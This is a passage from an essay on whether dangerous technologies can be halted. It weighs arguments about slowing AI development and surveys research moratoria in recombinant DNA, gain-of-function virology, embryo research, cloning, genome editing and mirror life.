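Biology is an exception, because extinction researchers are often willing to stop dangerous experiments on viruses. Cremer and Kemp had seen no convincing argument that stopping is easier there. They suspect that researchers treat the two fields differently because advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future they want, while virus experiments are not. Bostrom's broad definition of existential catastrophe lends this some support, because it might include a permanent ban on AI. But it would not include a twenty-year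 moratorium, so it is no reason to overlook moratoria. A more innocent explanation is that few laboratories do the most dangerous virus experiments and hardly anyone makes money from them.

The third premise is that the neglect rests on technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a course people cannot change. Cremer and Kemp count Bostrom's completion conjecture and Dafoe's more sophisticated account of competition as forms of it. They add a practical version, common among effective altruists, in which technologies can be stopped but trying is a poor use of money. They say all three lead researchers to stop considering restraint as an option. In the book version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) write more cautiously of an "apparent commitment" to determinism.

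Cremer and Kemp cite scholars of science and technology, who largely reject determinism. This is weak evidence against Dafoe, who developed his account as an answer to those scholars. Cremer and Kemp's historical examples are more useful. People used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. In the early Industrial Revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines, but factory owners adopted steam because they could put the engines in towns full of people desperate for work. Cremer and Kemp also credit a 1976 treaty with curbing research on weather weapons, though the treaty's effect is disputed.

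These cases refute the idea that the most efficient machine always wins, but they are weaker evidence against Dafoe's view. Owners who chose steam to get cheap labour were competing for profit, as he would expect. Centuries of ceremonial use show that a technology's practical use can be delayed for a long time, but not that anyone refused it. Cremer and Kemp show that determinism needs a defence and that people who rely on it often fail to give one, but they don't show that it is false.

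### Is a ban simpler than changing the order?

Cremer and Kemp's last premise concerns the proposed alternative, differential technological development. Like Dafoe, they doubt that people can rank technologies that do not exist yet. The technologies are also linked, so adjusting one affects the rest. They see no reason to think that adjusting many of them worldwide is more feasible than bans and moratoria, which they call simpler.

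The comparison holds for the ambitious version they describe, because nobody has the tools to set the pace of a dozen technologies in every country. A ban is also a clearer rule, because a single forbidden experiment violates it, whereas nobody could easily tell whether a country was developing something 20% too fast.

But most supporters of differential development would settle for much less than global control. A foundation that funds vaccine research slightly changes the order in which technologies arrive, and it needs no one else's permission. A ban on a technology that many laboratories could develop needs nearly all of them to comply. Small-scale differential development is therefore easier to carry out than a ban, though it may also achieve much less.

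A ban also has to identify its target in advance. The Soviet censors who saw no military value in Ufimtsev's work on radar would not have put it on a list of forbidden research. Governments need less foresight if they wait until the danger is obvious, but by then the knowledge may have spread, and Joy thought nobody could take it back. Links between technologies are also a problem for both policies. A ban on one line of research can block useful work that depends on it, as Kurzweil argued.

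The two policies differ most in what happens after a mistake. A government can lift a moratorium on research that proves harmless, but if it speeds up research that it wrongly believes to be protective, the results may be impossible to withdraw. Cremer and Kemp are right that advocates of changing the order of technological development have not shown their approach to be easier, but advocates of bans have not shown that bans are easier either.

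### Grace on slowing down AI

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, made a similar complaint about the people most worried about AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes how they had spent some fifteen years on the hugely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious because it would mean coordinating many people. She wanted them to apply the same standard to both. By slowing down she meant reducing the general speed of progress by any amount, shifting effort towards less risky work, or halting some kinds of work until there was strong confidence that they were safe. She thought some such measure was probably worth taking, but her main claim was that nobody had thought about these options enough to rule them all out.

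Her evidence of neglect came from her own conversations, and she admitted that she had seen only a small part of a large community. Part of her complaint was out of date three months later, when the Future of Life Institute published its open letter.

Grace suggested that people tend to treat any force as either overwhelming or nonexistent. They count a delay as no delay if it cannot last forever, and a regulation as useless if it would miss some projects. This fairly describes how people misuse the completion conjecture.

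She also argued that restraint is ordinary. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without a treaty. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug, penicillin, until 1939. The penicillin delay shows that incentives can be weaker than economists might expect, but it isn't an example of restraint, because nobody was holding back. The other cases do involve restraint, though none of those technologies would have given a government a quick military advantage over a rival, as advanced AI might.

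Grace answered the worry about rivals with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. She then added a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10 units. The table shows the average result for one player.

| Chance of disaster | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build | Best choice |
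|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 | Build |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 | Do not build |

With these numbers, building is always better when the chance of disaster is below 45% and always worse when it is above 90%. In between, each player wants to match the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up. She used them to argue that a rivalry over a dangerous technology need not be an arms race.

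Grace reports that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. At that level of risk, a player in this game should build. But the game treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction means losing 100 units instead of 10, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back once the risk exceeds about 8%. If the rival builds regardless, the threshold stays at 90%, because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Therefore, even someone who thinks extinction is far worse than defeat has a reason to build unless they can expect the rival to stop.

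She gives a different reason for not racing in a more elaborate model. Two developers divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. The other developer does best to put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than winning. This result depends on the rival using the safety work.

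Among the critics of slowing down, the blogger Scott Alexander had pointed out that safety advocates have most influence in the United States and over the most careful companies, so they would slow those down first and leave the lead to more reckless developers. Grace answered that people elsewhere can act too, and that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so. An agreement could therefore begin on either side, though Grace's argument is not evidence that either government wants one.

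Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because voters and businesses like the jobs and cures that research brings. He also feared that AI researchers would see safety advocates as enemies. Grace's medical examples answer the first point well, since governments often restrict research that could cure diseases. She replied to the second that many AI researchers share the concern and that none of them has a right to endanger everyone else.

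Others argue that a delay could make things worse. Safety research may be most useful shortly before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers have similar systems to study. And if chips keep improving during a pause, developers could advance suddenly when it ends. Grace thought these considerations could count for or against a delay and did not try to settle them. They matter less to whether a pause is possible than to when it should start and whether it should cover chips as well as training.

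Some readers who broadly agreed with her also worried about the allies a campaign would attract. Many people want to slow AI because it threatens jobs or copyright or spreads false information. Similar complaints apply to many technologies that endanger nobody's survival, and a pause designed to address these complaints might fail to cover the most dangerous systems or continue long after those systems were safe.

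## The case that a moratorium works only under certain conditions

People can support the same moratorium for different reasons. Some want time to study a danger, some think the activity is wrong whatever the studies find, and some are willing to stop only while they negotiate with a rival. If Herzog and Parson are right that a moratorium's design has to suit its purpose, a design that suits one of these purposes may defeat another, so "can technology be stopped?" is too general a question.

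### How to choose twelve cases

Twelve moratoria met Herzog and Parson's criteria. Each had to have clearly suspended a well-defined set of activities, and at least some of its supporters had to have meant it to be temporary or conditional. For practical reasons, they also required that it had taken effect, formally or in practice, and dated from about the middle of the twentieth century or later. It also had to have caused significant debate, in the United States or internationally, and other scholars had to have already written enough about it.

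All twelve moratoria took effect, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate or to learn how often, or why, governments or scientists reject a proposed moratorium. The selection rules excluded calls to suspend the editing of human embryos, for example, because nobody had enacted such a moratorium. The requirement of public debate probably also excluded halts that everyone accepted and soon forgot, so the twelve may make moratoria look more contentious than they usually are.

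Only five of the cases concern science and technology, and all five involve biology. The others include whaling, oil drilling and complaints under a trade treaty. They are good evidence about how suspensions work in general, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can hold back a new technology that promises great wealth or power.

### Three purposes and what each requires

A risk-management moratorium allows time to assess a danger and develop controls. It makes sense when an activity may do serious harm that nobody yet understands or controls, and is growing so fast that delaying a halt would make matters worse. One laboratory gains little time by stopping alone, so the halt has to be collective. Those doing the work may support it because they share the worry or because they prefer self-restraint to legislation. The moratorium must cover the dangerous work but allow research into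 how dangerous it is. It should end only when outsiders also trust the assessment and the controls. The biologists who suspended recombinant DNA experiments earned that trust, but the influenza researchers who suspended their most dangerous experiments in 2012 did not, because critics thought they were trying to reassure the public rather than consult it.

Principled-conflict moratoria are partial victories for people who think an activity is wrong in itself. These opponents would prefer a ban but lack the votes or authority for one, so they accept a suspension and hope to make it permanent. Herzog and Parson expect that people who engage in the activity will never support such a moratorium, so an outside authority has to impose it. The two sides share no single measure of success, since whatever pleases one hurts the other. At most, both can hope for a less bitter dispute or a technical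 advance that removes its cause, as when researchers found sources of stem cells other than embryos.

Scientific assessment rarely settles a dispute of this kind. In 1983 the parties to a treaty on marine pollution voluntarily stopped dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea until experts had assessed the risks. The experts reached no conclusion, so the parties extended the halt and appointed another panel. That panel found no evidence of significant harm but made general remarks about the importance of protecting the sea, and both sides quoted it. Political pressure and practical help did more to stop the dumping. Britain planned to continue, but its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. Russia dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan in October 1993, then changed its plans when Japan promised money for a processing plant. The parties had turned the moratorium into a ban by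 the end of 1993.

A bargaining moratorium helps parties who expect to gain from an agreement but might wreck the talks by grabbing an advantage first. In the 1990s, American companies could drill in the deepest parts of the Gulf of Mexico, but Mexico's state oil company could not. Mexicans feared that the Americans would drain shared reservoirs from the US side. A treaty in 2000 prohibited drilling within 1.4 nautical miles of the new boundary for ten years, and the ban was later extended to 2014. The two governments used the time to agree on how to develop the oil jointly, and then lifted the moratorium.

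The parties adopt a bargaining moratorium themselves, and it covers any acts they find tempting and provocative, whether or not those acts are dangerous. It has to be fair enough for all of them to comply and long enough for them to reach a deal. In the Gulf, the United States gave up only a few years of drilling in a narrow strip.

Herzog and Parson sort seven of their cases into a single type and treat five as mixtures:

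| Type | Activity | Who suspended it, and when | Position in early 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Recombinant DNA experiments | Biologists, 1974 | Resumed in 1975 under guidelines |
| Risk management | Experiments that make viruses more dangerous | Influenza researchers, 2012; US government (funding), 2014 | Funding halt in force |
| Principled conflict | Fetal and embryo research | US government (funding), from 1974 | Partial funding ban, renewed yearly |
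| Bargaining | New Antarctic territorial claims | Antarctic Treaty states, 1959 | In force |
| Bargaining | Nuclear tests | Nuclear powers, 1958–61 and from 1991 | Mostly in force |
| Bargaining | Drilling near the US–Mexico sea boundary | Both governments, 2000 | Ended with an agreement |
| Bargaining | Some trade complaints about intellectual property | World Trade Organization members, 1994 | Repeatedly extended |
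| Risk and principle | Dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea | Treaty parties, 1983 | Banned since 1993 |
| Risk and principle | Commercial whaling | International Whaling Commission, 1982 | In force, with exceptions |
| Risk and principle | Human cloning | US president (funding) and scientific societies, 1997 | No federal law against it |
| Principle and bargaining | Antarctic mining | Antarctic Treaty states, 1976 | In force for 50 years from the 1991 protocol |
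| Risk and bargaining | Approving genetically modified crops | Twelve EU states, 1999 | Approvals resumed in 2004 |

Sorting the cases takes a good deal of judgement. Herzog and Parson describe the Antarctic mining moratorium in one passage as partly a conflict of principle, and in another as a way of managing environmental risk. They also credit the halt on genetically modified crops with calming a conflict of principle, but don't list it under that type. Because they built the typology from these twelve cases, their fit with it doesn't show that it is right. They have only one pure example of a principled conflict, so their generalisations about that type are little more than conjectures, as they partly acknowledge.

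### Two halts among rivals

Nuclear testing is the case closest to an arms race, and the main nuclear powers tried twice to suspend it. In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded hundreds of bombs in the atmosphere. All three suspended their tests when they began negotiating a test ban in 1958. They resumed testing in 1961, after relations had worsened, the talks had stalled and France had tested its first bomb. Even so, in 1963 they agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

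The later halt has lasted far longer. The Soviet Union announced a moratorium in 1991 and France followed in 1992. The US Congress then stopped American tests until at least July 1993, and President Clinton extended the halt to last until a comprehensive test-ban treaty came into force. The United Nations General Assembly adopted that treaty in 1996, but it cannot take effect until all 44 states with nuclear technology ratify it, and at the end of 2015 eight had not, including the United States and China. The temporary halts therefore continued without an end date. France broke its moratorium in 1995 and restored it after international protests. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and announced moratoria afterwards. By early 2016 North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state without a moratorium, though critics accused Russia of conducting small explosions that the treaty would forbid.

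Herzog and Parson think the moratoria helped the negotiators by showing that stopping was practical, and then created an international norm strong enough to embarrass France. But governments also had much less to lose by stopping than before. The end of the Cold War reduced the need for new designs, and new technologies let governments stay confident in their weapons without exploding them. Sandbrink and colleagues would call those technologies substitutes. The failure of 1961 and the success since 1991 suggest that a halt among rivals is most likely to last when they are no longer giving up much. The nuclear powers also kept their weapons throughout, so neither halt required anyone to surrender an existing military advantage.

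Antarctica shows how careful drafting can reduce what states give up by stopping. By the 1940s seven states claimed territory there, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1948 the United States proposed shared administration of the continent, but only two countries supported it. Chile suggested freezing the dispute for five to ten years, so that states could explore without strengthening their claims or weakening anyone else's. Scientists and governments tried this informally during a joint research programme in 1957–58, and it worked well enough that twelve states wrote it into the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

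The Antarctic Treaty lets states keep the territorial claims they had already made and lets other states go on rejecting them. But while the treaty lasts, nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does in Antarctica, such as building another base, can strengthen its claim. In Dafoe's account of competition, states will do whatever gives them an advantage over their neighbours, and here the drafters removed the territorial advantage of expanding. Research has flourished since, and the parties have reached further agreements on governing the continent.

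The Antarctic Treaty was a favourable case for a moratorium because no claimant had to give up what it already had, and the United States had decided that free access was worth more than a claim of its own. It would be much harder to get a government to accept a moratorium that required it to abandon a programme that was giving it an advantage.

### Whaling and modified crops

Whaling nations started the International Whaling Commission to manage their industry. Through the 1960s it ignored its own scientists and set catch limits too high, and whale populations fell. Countries opposed to whaling then joined and gradually outnumbered the whalers. In 1982 they set the limit for all commercial whaling at zero, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions, citing the risk of extinction, uncertain population figures and cruelty. The moratorium took effect in 1986, and members promised to reconsider it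 after a scientific report in 1990.

The report concluded that whalers could hunt some populations sustainably, but the members refused to lift the moratorium until they had new procedures to enforce catch limits. The chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest. In early 2016, the members had still not agreed on the procedures. The commission's voting rule makes such deadlocks likely. Changing a catch limit requires a three-quarters majority, so the opponents of whaling needed that majority to impose the moratorium but only a little over a quarter of the votes to keep it.

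The moratorium greatly reduced whaling but did not end it. Norway had filed a formal objection, which exempted it, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan killed thousands of whales under an exception for scientific research, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling openly. Bailey (2008) asked why the idea that commercial whaling is unacceptable never became a settled international norm. Part of her answer is that the norm was ambiguous and that no community of experts formed to support it.

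The European Union's halt on genetically modified crops was never official. Under a 1990 law, a new crop needed approval at European level, and a large enough minority of national governments could block it. In June 1999 twelve governments, enough to block any approval, announced that they would suspend approvals until the EU had stricter rules on risk assessment, tracing and labelling. Approvals had already stopped by then. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the European Commission approved no new modified foods or crops between 1998 and 2004. Sources disagree about how unusual this was. FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005) reports 18 approved products between October 1991 and October 1998, while Herzog and Parson mention only two authorisations in eight years, perhaps because they used a narrower count.

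European officials contradicted one another about whether there was a moratorium. On 12 May 2003 the health commissioner, David Byrne, predicted that the moratorium would soon "be history", according to a US government statement in Times Higher Education (2003). The next day the trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, spoke of a "so-called" moratorium and pointed out that the EU was processing applications. The United States was bringing a complaint to the World Trade Organization, so admitting to a moratorium might have weakened the EU's defence. Lieberman and Gray (2006) subtitled their account, *The so-called ‘moratorium’ on the licensing of new genetically modified (GM) products*, "a study in ambiguity".

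The EU passed the stricter rules in 2001 and 2003 and approved a crop again in April 2004, though several countries still kept modified crops out of their fields. The halt had not settled the argument about risk. Opponents distrusted the official experts, and a government that denies having suspended anything can hardly organise an assessment of when to resume. Herzog and Parson suggest that the halt helped instead by wearing both sides out until they would consider a compromise.

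Before Herzog and Parson added ten more cases, Lieberman, Gray and Groom compared the European and whaling moratoria in *Moratoria in international politics* (2011). Officially, both moratoria postponed a decision until scientists knew more. They concluded that in practice the European moratorium calmed a dispute while the EU was under pressure from its own members over the environment and from the United States over trade, and the whaling moratorium served as a moral condemnation of killing whales.

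The course of each halt supports this reading. The European governments named a condition that legislators could meet, and approvals resumed after the legislators met it. The opponents of whaling received the scientific report they had asked for and then named another condition. A clear termination condition is therefore not enough if the people applying it do not want the moratorium to end.

### Do scientists comply?

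A moratorium with a sensible purpose can still fail if people ignore it. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), the physician Robert Cook-Deegan examined how well American scientists had complied with moratoria. He wrote the paper for a national commission that President Clinton had asked to advise on human cloning. He distinguished real moratoria from what he called "a ban I don't want to call a ban", and considered most of the restrictions on fetal research to be the latter.

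Cook-Deegan knew of no one who had broken the voluntary halt on recombinant DNA experiments, but he knew of two violations of the government guidelines that replaced it. Early in 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing other laboratories to clone the rat insulin gene used a carrier molecule that officials had provisionally approved but not yet certified. They had apparently misunderstood the difference. After learning of the mistake, one of them destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which was less safe than the first.

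The other violation was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without telling either what it was. His university's review board rejected his proposed trial the day after he treated the second patient. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several research grants.

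Cook-Deegan concluded that research moratoria generally hold, although isolated individuals may break them. The evidence that they hold is weaker than it looks, because the San Francisco violation became public only when a journalist reported it about six months later, and other violations may never have been discovered. How much an isolated violation matters depends on the technology. Cline endangered two people, but one person working on Joy's self-replicating machines might endanger everyone.

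Cook-Deegan also thought scientists complied partly because the rules were flexible and made scientific sense. He thought more burdensome rules would have led to more violations, and he doubted that researchers who accepted a short delay would accept a permanent limit. This weakens the case for using the recombinant DNA moratorium as a model for a halt lasting decades.

Research on in vitro fertilisation continued after the government cut off funding, at private centres that paid for it with patients' fees and donations. The government lost much of its influence over the research and could not monitor it properly. A funding moratorium works best where researchers have no other source of money, which is rarely true of a technology with obvious commercial uses.

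Legislation reaches private researchers, but it has other weaknesses. Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope's *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009) was the main article in the journal issue that followed a 2006 Arizona State University conference on whether governments should forbid any research (ASU News, *LST faculty published in journal*). One problem is that law is too imprecise for complex, fast-changing research. Another is that in the United States, it was unclear whether the constitutional protection of free speech extended to scientific research.

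Cook-Deegan gives a good example of an imprecise ban. In 1995 researchers proposed a way to prevent diseases of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell that a child inherits only from its mother. They would move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a healthy donor's egg, so that the child would have the donor's mitochondria. German law made inherited genetic changes a crime, so it very probably forbade this procedure, although legislators had been worried about something quite different. In the United States an advisory committee had written only that it would not consider such proposals "at present", and it could change its mind without a new law. Narrowly written laws against cloning had the opposite fault, because they did not cover new techniques that scientists developed.

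These examples support using guidelines and review committees rather than statutes while a technology is changing quickly. But guidelines and committees bind only people who accept them or who depend on funding from those who set them up.

### Applying the typology to new cases

Herzog and Parson's proposals for climate engineering show how much a moratorium's design should depend on its purpose. If the goal is to manage environmental risk, they would suspend only interventions large enough to be dangerous and let small experiments continue. If the goal is to help governments bargain, they would also suspend acts that might alarm other countries, such as concealing a capability or declaring a right to use it alone. The dozen or so powers able to act alone would adopt this second version and keep it until they had at least a provisional agreement on governing the technology. For either purpose,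 Herzog and Parson suggest a renewable initial term of about ten years.

They also predicted that principled opposition to climate engineering would lose influence as climate change got worse and people weighed one risk against another. So far this looks doubtful, given the later proposal for a non-use agreement and Tennessee's ban. However, some supporters of these measures may be worried about risk rather than opposed on principle, and opposition could still fade as the damage from climate change grows.

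Some critics accept that a small experiment is harmless but fear that it will create careers, budgets and expectations that eventually push governments into reckless use. This common worry fits none of the three types. Risk assessment doesn't address it, because such assessment examines the technology rather than the institutions that will control it. Herzog and Parson find the strongest versions of the argument unpersuasive, because those versions rely on loose analogies with other industries, but they take the milder ones seriously. They suggest a somewhat broader moratorium and research programmes that stop at fixed points unless someone decides to continue.

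The critics writing for Just Security argue that people usually remember moratoria as stricter than they were, which makes it harder to match a moratorium's design to its purpose. The 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for instance, was only an invitation, and it explicitly allowed some small-scale studies. If researchers and funders respond to a moratorium's reputation rather than its text, a carefully drawn exception for research may not protect the research.

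## What research moratoria in biology and climate engineering achieved

A research moratorium is meant to gain time, so it can fail even if every scientist obeys it. In biology and climate research, the announced length of a suspension has been a poor guide to how long it lasts. The influenza researchers who planned to stop for sixty days in 2012 stopped for a year. In 1974 the US Congress suspended funding for research on living embryos and fetuses for four months, and restrictions on embryo research are still in force.

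### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a committee of about a dozen eminent American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the two types of recombinant DNA experiment it considered most hazardous. The committee worried mainly that altered organisms might escape from a laboratory. It had no power to enforce the request, and some researchers thought the danger too slight to justify it, but Herzog and Parson report that everyone complied.

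The committee already knew how it wanted to use the pause. Seven months later, scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar in California, where they sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with precautions. Many of these precautions were routine in laboratories that handled very infectious organisms. The participants then agreed to resume the research, although a minority thought this was a blunder. They kept off limits experiments that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or more than ten litres of culture.

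The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 rather than binding regulations because officials wanted to move quickly and be able to change the rules. The guidelines formally covered only federally funded research, but most private biotechnology firms adopted them too, partly to head off stricter bills in Congress. Within months NIH began revising them, as evidence mounted that the people at Asilomar had overestimated the risks. Researchers have since done millions of these experiments without a hazardous incident.

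That record suggests the moratorium itself probably prevented no disaster. Its main product was a lasting set of rules that outsiders trusted. In August 2026, nearly fifty years later, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards. The biologists' task was easier because they could adapt existing precautions, and seven months would have been far too short to invent new ones. Herzog and Parson add that the biologists addressed accidents but not deliberate misuse, such as using the techniques to make a dangerous virus.

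### Influenza and the American funding pauses

In 2011 researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had modified H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it could spread between mammals. In January 2012, 39 leading influenza researchers suspended such experiments for sixty days, and in March they extended the halt indefinitely. They said they wanted to explain the benefits of the work, describe their precautions and give governments time to review their policies. The halt did not affect existing knowledge, and journals published both original studies in 2012.

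The researchers resumed in January 2013 in countries that had approved rules for the work, which the United States had not yet done. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the American rules came out in late February and that the risk assessment NIH had called for was still unfinished. Some of the pause was useful, since the World Health Organization wrote guidance on laboratory safety and NIH held an international workshop. But the researchers whose work was in question had themselves decided when to stop and when the public had heard enough for them to resume, and the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complained that "many influenza scientists engaged in an academic exercise of self-justification".

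Confidence fell further in 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories. That October the Obama administration stopped funding experiments that might make influenza or the SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked privately funded researchers to pause such work too. The pause affected only about two dozen experiments, but some virologists said it delayed routine work on seasonal flu vaccines and the ongoing MERS epidemic.

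Officials expected the pause to last a year, but it lasted more than three. NIH lifted it in December 2017, once advisers had completed a risk assessment and the health department had set up a process for reviewing each such project before funding it. The pause led to the outside scrutiny that had been missing in 2013.

The policy kept changing after the new process was introduced. In May 2024 the White House widened the rules, and Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, China. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to write a stricter policy and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. The deadline passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist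 who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House released in July, bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if it could seriously harm society. If researchers think a project might merely have the potential for such an outcome, a new independent body must review it first. Officials must reconsider the policy at least every four years, but they set no condition for lifting the prohibition, so the suspension that began in 2025 has become a funding ban.

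The drafters admit that stopping all such research would require a new law. Meanwhile, they rely on conditions attached to federal grants. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report any similar work it does with other money, and one that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives some idea of how much a moratorium can disrupt research. Agencies had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, thought the policy's wording was so uncertain that it could be too permissive or too strict. His concern is reasonable, because the drafters wrote that dangerous research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but in a footnote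 to their definition they tell readers to weigh its medical benefits against the harm.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected to prohibition itself. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should instead pay for safer facilities and better training. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended until agencies finish their guidance and set up the reviews. The researchers on those projects had already waited more than a year, mostly for officials to write rules.

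### Fetal research and human cloning

The longest American suspension began in 1974 as a four-month moratorium on experiments on aborted fetuses, the shortest planned for any of the American suspensions. Many people had feared that such experiments would increase after the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973. The moratorium gave a national commission time to advise, and it did. Officials lifted the moratorium in 1975 and required an ethics board to review proposals instead. In 1980 the board's charter and funding expired, and nobody renewed them. Researchers could no longer get the approval they needed, so the suspension resumed without a vote.

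Congress turned this accident into a legal prohibition in 1985 and lifted it in 1993. Three years later it barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, and it has renewed that restriction in every health budget since. Under this wording, George W. Bush allowed funding for work on embryonic stem cells that scientists had already extracted, and Barack Obama extended it to newer ones, but neither could fund the extraction itself. The original four months had produced advice and regulations, but no agreement about whether an embryo has the moral standing of a person.

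Human cloning provoked an even faster response. In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within ten days, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off. The biotechnology industry's trade association agreed immediately, and several scientific societies later adopted five-year moratoria.

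Clinton gave his bioethics commission ninety days to report on human cloning. Its members had trouble agreeing about the ethics, so they based their case for a ban largely on the danger to a cloned child, which was likely to shrink as the technique improved. They recommended a law that would expire after three to five years, but Congress never passed one. In 1998 a scientist announced that he would clone people before anyone could forbid it, and the Food and Drug Administration replied that he would need its permission. Senators then proposed making it a crime to create any human embryo by the method used for Dolly. Drug companies and medical organisations, which wanted to use such embryos in research, campaigned against the bill, and its opponents in the Senate blocked it with a filibuster.

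Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Technical difficulty may be part of the reason, but Chinese researchers cloned two monkeys by essentially the same method in 2018. Sandberg thinks the restrictions succeeded because hardly anyone wants the technology. That is plausible, because most people who want a child have safer ways to have one, and a clone would give a government no obvious advantage over its rivals. The moratoria probably mattered more for embryo research, because they calmed the public enough for scientists to defeat a much broader law.

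### Heritable genome editing

More people might want to edit an embryo's genes than to clone themselves, especially if they carry a serious inherited disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. There was no international moratorium at the time. The organisers of a 2015 summit had said that going ahead would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed, but left enforcement to each country. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

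The 2019 call for a five-year moratorium was partly a response to this case. It proposed voluntary commitments by governments rather than a treaty, so that each country would keep control of its own decisions. After the five years, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted others and had broad support at home. Critics thought a moratorium would be hard to enforce or end, and preferred detailed standards that researchers would have to meet.

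Governments did not adopt the proposal, so we cannot tell from this case whether such a moratorium would hold. Many countries had their own prohibitions, however. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2023, the organisers of another international summit concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable.

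In May 2025, three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium, just after the five-year one that the earlier group had wanted would have ended. Later that year, several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to research embryo editing with private money. A funding moratorium would not affect them. A regulator could still keep them from treating patients in the United States, but perhaps not from treating Americans in a country with looser rules.

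He Jiankui's case also shows a weakness in relying on professional disapproval. Almost all of his colleagues condemned the experiment after the children were born, but some scientists had heard about his plans beforehand and said nothing publicly. A moratorium might have given them a clearer reason to report him and, if it had included a reporting channel, somewhere to do so.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

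In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules and might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could therefore spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Built-in safeguards, such as making the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, would not be enough, because someone else could remove them or use the same method to build a bacterium without them.

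Adamala and colleagues oppose any research aimed at making mirror bacteria. They also want to keep anyone from making two of the main ingredients, a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins, and they suggest considering whether to monitor purchases of some chemical building blocks. They would not restrict most research on mirror molecules, because the molecules break down slowly in the body and may make good drugs. The restrictions would last unless "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. Researchers could look for some of that evidence without building an organism, by testing how the immune system reacts to single mirror molecules.

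Conditions for restraint are very favorable in mirror-life research. Congressional Research Service (2025) found only two American grants for the work, made in 2019 and worth nearly $4 million together. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. Chemists can produce the useful molecules by other means, so researchers would lose little by giving up the organism. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), several scientists who once pursued mirror bacteria now agree that nobody should create them.

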